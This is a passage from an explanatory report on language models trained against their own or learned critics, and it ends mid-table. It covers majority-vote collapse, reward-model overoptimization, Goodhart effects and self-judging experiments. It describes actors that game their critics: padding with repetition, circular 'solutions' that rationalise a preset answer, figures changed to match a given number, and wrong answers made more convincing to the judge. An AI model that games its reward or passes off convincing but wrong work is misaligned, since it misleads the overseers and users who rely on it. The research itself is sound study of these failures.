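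Sharpening improves accuracy only if the model's high-probability answers tend to be right. To test this, Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved the models they tried it on.

They also prove that, for any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities, the worst-case number of samples grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the starting probability of the likeliest answer. If p is one in a thousand, the answer turns up about once in a thousand attempts, and the critic cannot reward it until it does. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can do better, but only under further assumptions about the model.

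### A majority vote as the critic

A majority vote is another internal critic. The actor answers the same question several times, and each answer that reaches the most common result scores 1 while the others score 0. This requires a program to compare final results, but no judging prompt.

The same optimum shows what the vote does. An answer that scores 1 has its probability multiplied by e^(1/β), and an answer that scores 0 has it multiplied by e⁰, which is 1. If the majority answer starts with probability p, rescaling gives

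new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p at 0.4 and β at 1, the numerator is 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087 and the new probability is 1.087/1.687, or about 0.64. If the improved actor then becomes the reference for another full step, the probability rises to 0.83, and after a third step it is 0.93. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a wrong majority answer gains as much as a right one.

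Average accuracy can still rise a great deal. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, and the actor gives it with probability 0.4 on each. On the other 40, the majority answer is wrong and has probability 0.4, while the right answer has probability 0.2. Average accuracy starts at 32 per cent, reaches about 57 per cent after three full steps, and can approach 60 per cent. On the 40 questions with a wrong majority, the chance of a right answer falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. This would produce the pattern that Song and colleagues found, with better single attempts and fewer successes among many attempts.

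The growth repeats only if the reference is updated to the current model after each step. If the penalty always used the original model as its reference and the vote stayed the same, the optimum would remain at 0.64 however long training ran.

### What the convergence proof assumes

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues examine this kind of training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means that the reward doesn't use correct answers. In Theorem 1, they state that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 at the geometric rate e^(−1/β), so each step should multiply the remaining distance from 1 by that factor.

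The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum for that step. The main text states the second assumption more weakly, requiring only that the probability rises each time. That would not be enough, because a probability can keep rising without ever passing 0.7.

If η is the fraction covered, each update near the end multiplies the remaining distance by roughly

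1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

For a full step, η is 1 and the factor is e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β is 1. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor is 0.94. The theorem's rate therefore applies only to full steps, and only in the limit. In the worked example, the first full step leaves 59 per cent of the distance.

A single gradient step generally covers only part of the distance, and that fraction can become arbitrarily small. For an actor with two possible answers, where p is the probability of the answer the critic scores higher, a small step of the basic policy gradient changes p in proportion to p²(1 − p)². As p approaches 1, these steps shrink faster than the remaining distance, 1 − p, so p still converges to 1 but more slowly than at any geometric rate.

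He and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time and drawing 1,024 answers for each vote. The majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from about 7–15 per cent to 98.5–99.8 per cent after 50 steps. This supports the tendency but not the stated rate, which can't be calculated for their default runs because they use no KL penalty and so have no β. Those runs also draw only eight answers per vote, so the majority can more easily change by chance.

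### Early gains and later collapse

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run used majority votes as the reward and another used the correct answers. They tested both actors on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Early in training, the actor trained on votes matched the one trained on correct answers and sometimes did better.

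With further training, the votes became more unanimous, so the reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the size of the update batches and the KL penalty. Some of these settings greatly changed how soon the actor collapsed. With the smallest update batches, it collapsed within 20 steps. With 32 answers per question it collapsed within 180 steps, while with eight it lasted through a full pass over the data. More answers make a vote more reliable, but they also strengthened the push towards the majority. When the researchers combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the actor collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

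Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The penalty probably did so little because 1/β is 200 in the formula for the optimum, and a factor of e²⁰⁰ outweighs almost any starting probability.

The same study tested four scores based on confidence. They all reward certainty, but they led to different failures.

| Score | What earns a high score | What happened during training |
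|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common result | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the chosen words | Repetitive text |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetitive text |

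The probability score multiplies the probabilities of all the words, so longer text scores lower. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35, and a hundred such words give less than 0.00003. The two entropy scores are averages over the words, so the actor can raise them by adding repeated text, which is easy to predict.

Theorem 1 cannot explain the fall on its own. If the majority on every question stayed the same, accuracy would settle at the share of questions with a right majority, 60 per cent in the example above. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real actor uses the same weights for all of them, so an update for one question can change its answers to others. In a test that points to this effect, He and colleagues recorded the votes on 1,024 questions once and then made 1,024 updates towards those fixed results. Agreement with the votes reached 100 per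 cent, and accuracy on all three test sets dropped to zero.

### Single problems and small datasets

To test whether training corrects errors or only strengthens existing preferences, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 mathematics problems, using the trajectory-level entropy score. In 22 cases, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. When an answer improved, the highest-scoring sample had usually been correct during training even though the greedy answer was wrong, so the score favored correct answers that the model already produced some of the time.

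Training on one problem could also affect the model's answers to others. For six problems, the highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong. After training on any one of these six, the model correctly answered two other test problems that it had previously got wrong. But both had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct, and this is weak evidence for a general benefit.

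The size of the dataset mattered more. He and colleagues trained actors on subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each, using majority votes. Actors trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more learned to raise the reward without getting more answers right. The difference between the 32-problem and 512-problem sets appeared in all three repetitions. The actor also moved about twice as far from its starting distribution with 512 problems as with 32. The researchers suggest that a small dataset lets the actor memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. Training on the 40 problems of one test set, without their answers, raised accuracy on that set and on another.

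Accuracy improved even when the votes were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the majority answer was incorrect and trained on those votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers in training were still all wrong, yet the actor did better on two test sets, so it cannot have learned this from correct answers. *No Free Lunch*, a 2025 analysis they cite, attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format. This would fit the formatting gains that Song and colleagues found, but He and colleagues did not test whether it explains the result with wrong votes.

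### Using the time to collapse as a measurement

Models differ in how long they can train this way before collapsing, and He and colleagues propose using the difference to choose a starting model for ordinary reinforcement learning. Their Model Collapse Step is the first training step at which the rewards from the votes match the true rewards less than 1 per cent of the time. It ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. Measuring all seven took about 1.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 6.7 billion for training each of them on correct answers.

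Under the researchers' definition, the measure requires the true rewards to tell when agreement has fallen below 1 per cent. They describe it as needing no correct answers, but that is true only of the training. A developer could use the measure on a labelled set of mathematics problems, but not directly in a field without labels. Agreement that low also means almost total failure, so the measure would come far too late as a signal to stop training.

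### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable and that better settings only delay it. Their main run supports this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a large dataset, but their other evidence is more mixed.

A wider comparison covered 11 Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. All the Llama models collapsed, the base version by step 40. One Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, and a Qwen model specialised in mathematics also remained stable. These runs made only one pass through the data, so both models might have failed later. Larger models were not more stable, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

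The self-certainty score is another exception. In the tests that varied the number of answers per question, training on it did not collapse at any setting, but brought little improvement. He et al. outline an argument for why the other confidence scores lead to sharpening, but note that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

Another result conflicts with the assumption that majorities stay fixed. The researchers trained two Qwen mathematics models on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition using only votes. The smaller model's initial majority answers were right on about 37 per cent of the problems, and its average accuracy after training was 49 per cent. The corresponding figures for the larger model were 51 and 68 per cent. If every majority had stayed the same, average accuracy could not have passed the initial majority accuracy, so some majorities must have changed from wrong to right.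 The gains amount to only about three and a half problems for the smaller model and five for the larger one, but they show that training on votes can sometimes take a model beyond its initial majority answers.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that small models trained for long enough on many problems usually collapse when the reward is their own agreement or confidence. The study leaves out general self-rewarding methods, such as Self-Rewarding Language Models. The proof does not cover them either, because a judge can score an answer low even if the actor is likely to produce it. Neither the study nor the proof shows whether training with such judges also brings gains that later collapse.

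### A puzzle that is easy to check

He and colleagues did test one judge that reads the answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one only requires doing the arithmetic and confirming that each number appears exactly once. They adapted one of their judging prompts from RLSR (Reinforcement Learning from Self Reward), a 2025 method that they say uses Countdown for this reason.

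Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 4,000 puzzles. Each model proposed expressions and then judged them true or false, with the verdict as the reward. Both models became more accurate on new puzzles than when the reward was confidence. Around step 200, agreement between the verdicts and the true results fell as the actor began to exploit the judge. Agreement later recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

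He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is right. In this report it still counts as a self-judge, because the model did the checking in this experiment and could make mistakes. A program that computed the result would be an external check.

The judge also had to be able to follow its instructions. As with sudoku, an easy check helped only a model that could carry it out. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts tested, a detailed one that told it to immediately reject anything that was not an arithmetic expression. A version of the same model that had already been trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

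## Why does maximising a learned critic also raise its errors?

In the Countdown experiment, the actor exploited its critic for a time. This can happen even when a critic has no consistent bias. Its errors may average zero across all the actor's answers, but the highest-scoring answers will include a disproportionate number that it overrated, and training makes those answers more likely.

### Picking the highest of several scores

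The effect already appears when designers select answers without any training. Suppose that

score = target value + error

and that, across an actor's answers to a question, both parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is also independent of the target value. The variances add up, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.

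The actor writes 16 answers and the designers keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n sampling. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution lies 1.77 above the mean on average, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the real part of such a score. With both means at zero, it is

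expected target value = score × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so the winning answer is really 1.25 better than average, and the other 1.25 of its score is error. If the critic is less accurate and its errors have variance 4, the winning score rises from 2.5 to 3.95, but the real gain falls from 1.25 to 0.79.

Gao and colleagues class this as a mild form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is mild because harder selection still helps. In the first example, half of every extra point of score reflects real quality, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is actually 2.29 points better than average.

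### Rare but very large errors

That reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the values get larger, so huge values are rare but not negligible.

Suppose a second critic scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right and adds an error between 50 and 1,000, unrelated to the answer's quality, to the remaining one. Because this error is bounded, its distribution is not strictly heavy-tailed, but it behaves like a heavy-tailed one over this range. Whenever the sample contains such an answer, maximising the critic's score selects it.

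| Answers sampled | Real gain with normal errors | Real gain with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

The second critic is clearly better with up to 100 answers. But a sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains several overrated answers, and the one with the largest error gets the highest score whatever its quality.

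*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast for answers that score above a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of the target value and have a heavy enough tail, the average target value of these answers falls back to that of an unselected answer. If the tail is light enough and the target value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

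They also show that a KL penalty may not help. Suppose the probability that the reference model's answer scores above t is 1/t². An actor copies the reference model 99 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 1 per cent it gives an answer that scores above 1,000. This alone adds at least 10 to its average score. Under the reference model such answers have a probability of one in a million, so the divergence is

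0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

The actor can achieve the same with less divergence by giving, once in every 100,000 answers, one that scores above a million. These rare answers still add at least 10 to its average score, but the divergence falls below 0.0002. Since the actor otherwise behaves like the reference model, its true quality hardly changes. With a lighter tail, where the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, both strategies would have a divergence of about 10, and using rarer, higher-scoring answers would not reduce it.

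Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They then used an optimisation method to search for word sequences with unusually high scores. An actor that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of more than 13.

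This is reassuring about easy exploits in one reward model. However, a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the errors. The favourable theorems also assume the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption.

### How training goes further than selection

Best-of-n sampling can multiply an answer's probability by at most n, because every sample comes from the original actor. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the actor the previous update produced and small changes accumulate.

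Suppose a judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be arbitrarily large. One worthless answer scores 1, and every other answer scores 0.5. The actor initially gives the worthless answer with a probability of one in a million. Best-of-16 sampling raises this to at most 16 in a million. Under the KL-penalised optimum from earlier, the answer's probability relative to the others grows by a factor of exp(0.5/β). With β at 0.05, the factor is about 22,000 and the final probability is roughly 2 per cent. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 72 billion and the actor gives almost no other answer. A training run has to sample the answer before it can reinforce it, but if similar answers also score slightly too high, gradual updates can lead the actor to it.

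Language-model judges have flaws of this kind before any actor trains against them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that compare a response with a reference answer. Many, including leading commercial models, accepted responses that contained no attempt at a solution. Tests on ordinary answers would probably miss this flaw, because actors seldom write such responses at the start of training. A self-judge in a closed loop does not even have a reference answer.

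Training the actor can also make the critic less accurate, even if the critic's weights stay fixed. Developers usually measure a critic's accuracy on answers from the original actor, but the updated actor writes different ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which the better answers are also longer. The model may learn that longer is always better, and an actor that keeps lengthening its answers eventually passes the point where this is true. The critic's errors then grow in the direction the actor is moving, instead of varying randomly around the target value.

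Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey reward models for reasoning in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They report that many still generalise poorly when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They also warn that accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how useful a reward model will be in training.

### Overestimation in value functions

Researchers on classical reinforcement learning met the same problem in value functions. Many methods learn a forecast Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and update it towards

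r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action with the highest forecast in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each forecast is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher forecast is +1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.5 although neither action is worth anything.

This surplus then becomes part of the forecast for the preceding state. If every state has two such actions and the errors are drawn anew at each update, the average overestimate b settles where b = γ(b + 0.5). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, b is 49.5, which is 99 times the surplus from a single choice.

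An actor-critic method with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, moves the actor a little in the direction that raises the critic's forecast, rather than comparing all the actions and taking the one with the highest forecast. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that under some basic assumptions this still leads to overestimation. They also compared a standard algorithm's forecasts with the returns its actor earned in two simulated walking tasks, and the forecasts were clearly too high. When the critic overrates a poor action, the actor chooses it more often, and the inflated forecast enters later updates.

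Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two forecasts in each update. This can make forecasts too low, but they consider that much less harmful because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error. The two critics need to make different mistakes. When the researchers used a slightly older copy of the same critic as the second critic, the two were so similar that the method brought little improvement. Developers who combine several reward models have the same problem.

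### Offline reinforcement learning

In TD3 the agent keeps acting, so an overrated action eventually leads to lower rewards than the critic predicted, which corrects the critic's estimate. Offline reinforcement learning, the approach behind Dreamer 4, lacks this correction because it trains on a fixed record of actions and rewards. It is therefore the closest classical case to training on a critic's scores alone.

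The record supplies r in the update above, but it may contain nothing like the action a′ that the current actor selects. Q(s′, a′) is then a neural network's estimate for an unfamiliar input. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The estimate may be too low or too high, but an actor trained to maximise Q will favour actions whose values are overestimated.

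They demonstrated this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and trained at the same time on the same data, but only one controlled the robot to generate it. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps recorded from a trained expert. It soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates for them rose rapidly, and it failed to learn the task. Using expert data did not prevent this, because a record of expert behaviour contains little information about what happens after bad actions.

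Their remedy was to have a separate network propose actions similar to the recorded ones, which the actor adjusts slightly and chooses among. In all their tasks, the resulting agent matched or beat the policy that had produced the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari games. It tested existing offline algorithms on data from a single policy, and they did worse than that policy. The algorithms that performed best also had stable value estimates.

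Conservative Q-Learning corrects the critic instead of restricting the actor. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the critic's usual prediction error:

weight × (average forecast for actions the actor favours − average forecast for recorded actions)

Minimising this penalty lowers the forecasts for the actions the actor favours and raises those for recorded actions. When an action belongs to both groups, the two effects cancel. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that recorded rewards anchor the forecasts for familiar actions, so the penalty mostly lowers those for unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the penalty's weight is large enough and some technical conditions hold, the critic's average forecast for the actor's behaviour does not exceed its true value.

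They tested this by comparing the critics' forecasts with the returns the trained actors earned. The table gives the results for one Hopper dataset, which mixes runs by a mediocre policy and an expert one.

| Method | Forecast minus true value |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-Learning | −43 |
| Lower of 2 critics | 3,710,000 |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 24,050 |
| BEAR, which keeps the actor near the recorded actions | 66 |

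Without new rewards, taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as in TD3, was far from enough to prevent overestimation, and even with 20 critics a large overestimate remained. All the critics had learned from the same data, which didn't cover the actions they were scoring.

A cautious critic is not enough to produce a good actor. On this dataset, Conservative Q-Learning reached a normalised score of 111.0, while imitating the recorded actions reached 111.9. BEAR scored only 4.0 despite its fairly accurate forecasts. Pessimism helped on another Hopper dataset, collected from several policies, where Conservative Q-Learning scored 48.6, BEAR 25.3 and imitation 11.8.

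Offline learning is only partly comparable to a closed language-model loop. An offline critic bases its forecasts on other forecasts, so its errors can grow into the millions, while a frozen judge that scores finished answers does not compound its errors. But offline learning has recorded rewards to anchor part of the critic, which a closed loop lacks.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model acting as the actor can raise a learned critic's scores before its true performance suffers. Human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and defined its scores as the true performance.

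The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised an actor against a smaller model's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold model scored the results, but the optimisation did not use those scores.

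In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original actor. The gold score, measured from the original actor's average, followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α, which describes the early gain, and β, which describes the later loss, are fitted to the data separately for each method. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for the very beginning of training.

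Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors it would have kept rising, as in the first example above. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the actor's answers moving away from the reward model's training data. They found that β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, which fits this explanation if larger models cope better with unfamiliar answers. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

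Actors with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the critic sooner. It gained less because it started from a higher score. A KL penalty mainly stopped the actor from moving further from its starting point, much as ending the run early would have done, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. The researchers caution that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

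At equal divergence, reinforcement learning produced both the gain and the later loss more slowly than best-of-n. It also reached a higher peak when the researchers compared the methods by the smaller model's score. Training is therefore not always more damaging than best-of-n, but the danger is that it can continue far beyond the peak, whereas each further step in best-of-n requires many times more samples.

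The design also leaves out some sources of error. The gold model and the models trained to imitate it had the same architecture, so their scores may have matched more closely than a reward model's would match a person's. The experiment also treats the gold scores as the truth, which excludes the mistakes people make when judging answers. The actors were too weak to deceive a critic deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for actors that can.

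### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also appears in much newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained two actors from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps on the scores of reward models that had learned from human preferences. One actor replied to counselling patients and the other wrote short stories. The reward-model scores rose throughout, but the counselling actor's score on an external benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The story-writing actor's score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

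The actors had learned to repeat the same words across texts. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is a serious fault in a single text, so a reward model that scores texts one at a time can easily miss the repetition. The repetition is visible without the benchmarks, which are themselves only estimates of quality.

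Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with methods related to DPO, which need no separate reward model. Removing the explicit critic therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the preference data is still an imperfect measure of the target.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true gain is at most roughly proportional to

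√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence the actor may use and M is the number of comparisons. While K is the smaller term, the gain can grow with √K, the same quantity as d in the earlier curves. Once K exceeds log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the critic's errors.

The experiment testing the dependence on M used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each reward model's peak was its highest true gain across different amounts of selection. For the smallest reward model, trained on error-free comparisons, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and √M explained 80.3 per cent. The first two are so close that the exact form is uncertain for that model. The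 tests favoured √log M more clearly for the larger reward models.

Under either form, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises √log M by less than 3 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers that imitates KL-penalised training, so we don't yet know whether the rule holds for actors that are actually trained.

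The theorem assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A pretrained judge has also learned from other text, so M does not measure all of its information. But a loop without external reward adds no comparisons, so M stays fixed while K grows with every update that moves the actor further from its starting point.

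## Do such actors become more correct or only more convincing?

Two experiments from 2026 trained language models on their own verdicts about answers and got different results. Both used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with known whole-number answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy without using it as the reward. In one experiment, the actor's accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. In the other, accuracy stayed near 20 per cent while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent.

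### A large gain followed by a collapse

Rentschler and Roberts started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. The actor wrote six solutions to each problem, and its only reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" For comparison, they trained the same model with the same settings but rewarded it with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Over six trials, the self-judged actor soon passed 90 per cent and, for the length of training tested, did almost as well as the actor trained on correct answers.

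With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In one example, a restaurant delivers free on orders of at least $18. A customer orders two burgers at $3.20, two portions of fries at $1.90 and two milkshakes at $2.40. The total is $15, so he needs to spend $3 more. The actor wrote "Answer: 12" before doing any arithmetic, then gave the order's total as $18 and finished with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. This looks like a worked solution, but the steps only lead back to the 12 it started with. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that such solutions exploit acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

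An answer key did not prevent this rationalising either. In a separate experiment, each training question included the correct answer, and each test question included a random number instead. Actors rewarded for correct answers, whether by the key or by the self-judge, learned to justify whatever number they saw. In one solution, the actor first calculated the correct total of 366 downloads, then changed one month's figure from 126 to 300 so that the total matched the 540 in the question. When the judge was instead asked whether the solution led logically to an answer, even a wrong one, the actor mostly ignored the random number and got over 80 per cent of the test problems right.

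Rentschler and Roberts also tried a panel of judges made up of the actor itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the judges' average log-probability for "Yes". It rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed because the actor found patterns that most of the judges scored highly.

Including the correct answer in the judging prompt for a small share of the problems helped much more. When this was done for 10 per cent of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long run, and with 1 per cent it fell only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think these problems keep the judge's standard for correctness stable.

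The logarithmic score may also help explain why 1 per cent was nearly enough. Suppose that late in training the judge gives all six solutions to an ordinary problem a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. Their scores then lie between −0.05 and −0.01, so no advantage is larger than 0.04. On a problem where the judge can see the correct answer, it might give one right solution 0.99 and five wrong ones 0.001 each. The right solution's advantage is then about 5.75, more than 100 times as large. One such problem can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones if at least one of its six solutions is right. This version is no longer a closed loop, because the correct answers are an external signal.

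### A rising score with no gain in accuracy

The second experiment is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). It used Qwen3-4B, a version of the same model that had been trained further after pretraining. In each round, the actor answered 128 questions four times each. The same model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one, and accepted those that scored 0.5 or more. DPO then trained the actor to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected answer to the same question. The main experiment had two such rounds, and Zhou ran it three times with different random seeds.

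Zhou deliberately limited the actor's reasoning by switching off its longer "thinking" mode and requiring it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed data format. This kept accuracy low, so the actor produced plenty of wrong answers that the judge could accept.

Zhou measured true accuracy with a hidden audit, in which a program checked the actor's final answers to all 1,319 test problems against the reference answers. The judge never saw the reference answers, and training never used them.

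| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap | 50.7 points | 73.5 points |

More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted most wrong answers. Training added about 23 points to the gap. In a longer test of five rounds on 128 audit questions, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 90 per cent and accuracy stayed roughly flat.

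In a control run, Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the reference. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the judge's acceptance rate barely changed. With the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points in this comparison while accuracy stayed flat. The inflated acceptance therefore came from the reward, not DPO. But 3 points is a very small gain for training on correct answers. The actor had little chance to become more accurate under any reward, so its flat accuracy is only weak evidence that self-judging cannot teach mathematics.

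Zhou also checked whether the answers had changed or the judge had become more lenient. A judge frozen at its original weights accepted 65 per cent of the actor's wrong answers on the 128 audit questions before training and 89 per cent after one round. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the actor had learned to write wrong answers that the same judge was more likely to accept. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

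### The size of the gap

The gap depends on how often the actor is right and on the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. Let a be the actor's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

acceptance = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am

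Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036. The first term is 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515 and the second is 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.008, so the gap is 0.507, as in the table.

The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts everything, so that f is 1 and m is 0. Zhou calls this limit a falsifiable bound, but it follows from arithmetic, because acceptance cannot exceed 100 per cent. A version that uses the accuracy from before training could fail, but only if accuracy fell during training. The empirical finding is how close the gap came to the limit.

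| Actor | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning limited | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning limited | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

With limited reasoning, the actors reached over 90 per cent of the largest possible gap. The last row comes from TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that invite common misconceptions. There the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true.

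The judge's verdicts lost their value during training. Before training, 28 per cent of accepted answers were right, compared with 3 per cent of rejected ones. After training, in the seed for which Zhou gives the full figures, the judge accepted 96.5 per cent of right answers and 90.6 per cent of wrong ones. Only about 21 per cent of accepted answers were right, hardly more than the share of right answers overall.

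### Other judges accept the same mistakes

An actor could have learned the quirks of one judge. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to models that were not used in the training. The table shows, for one seed, the share of wrong answers that each model accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
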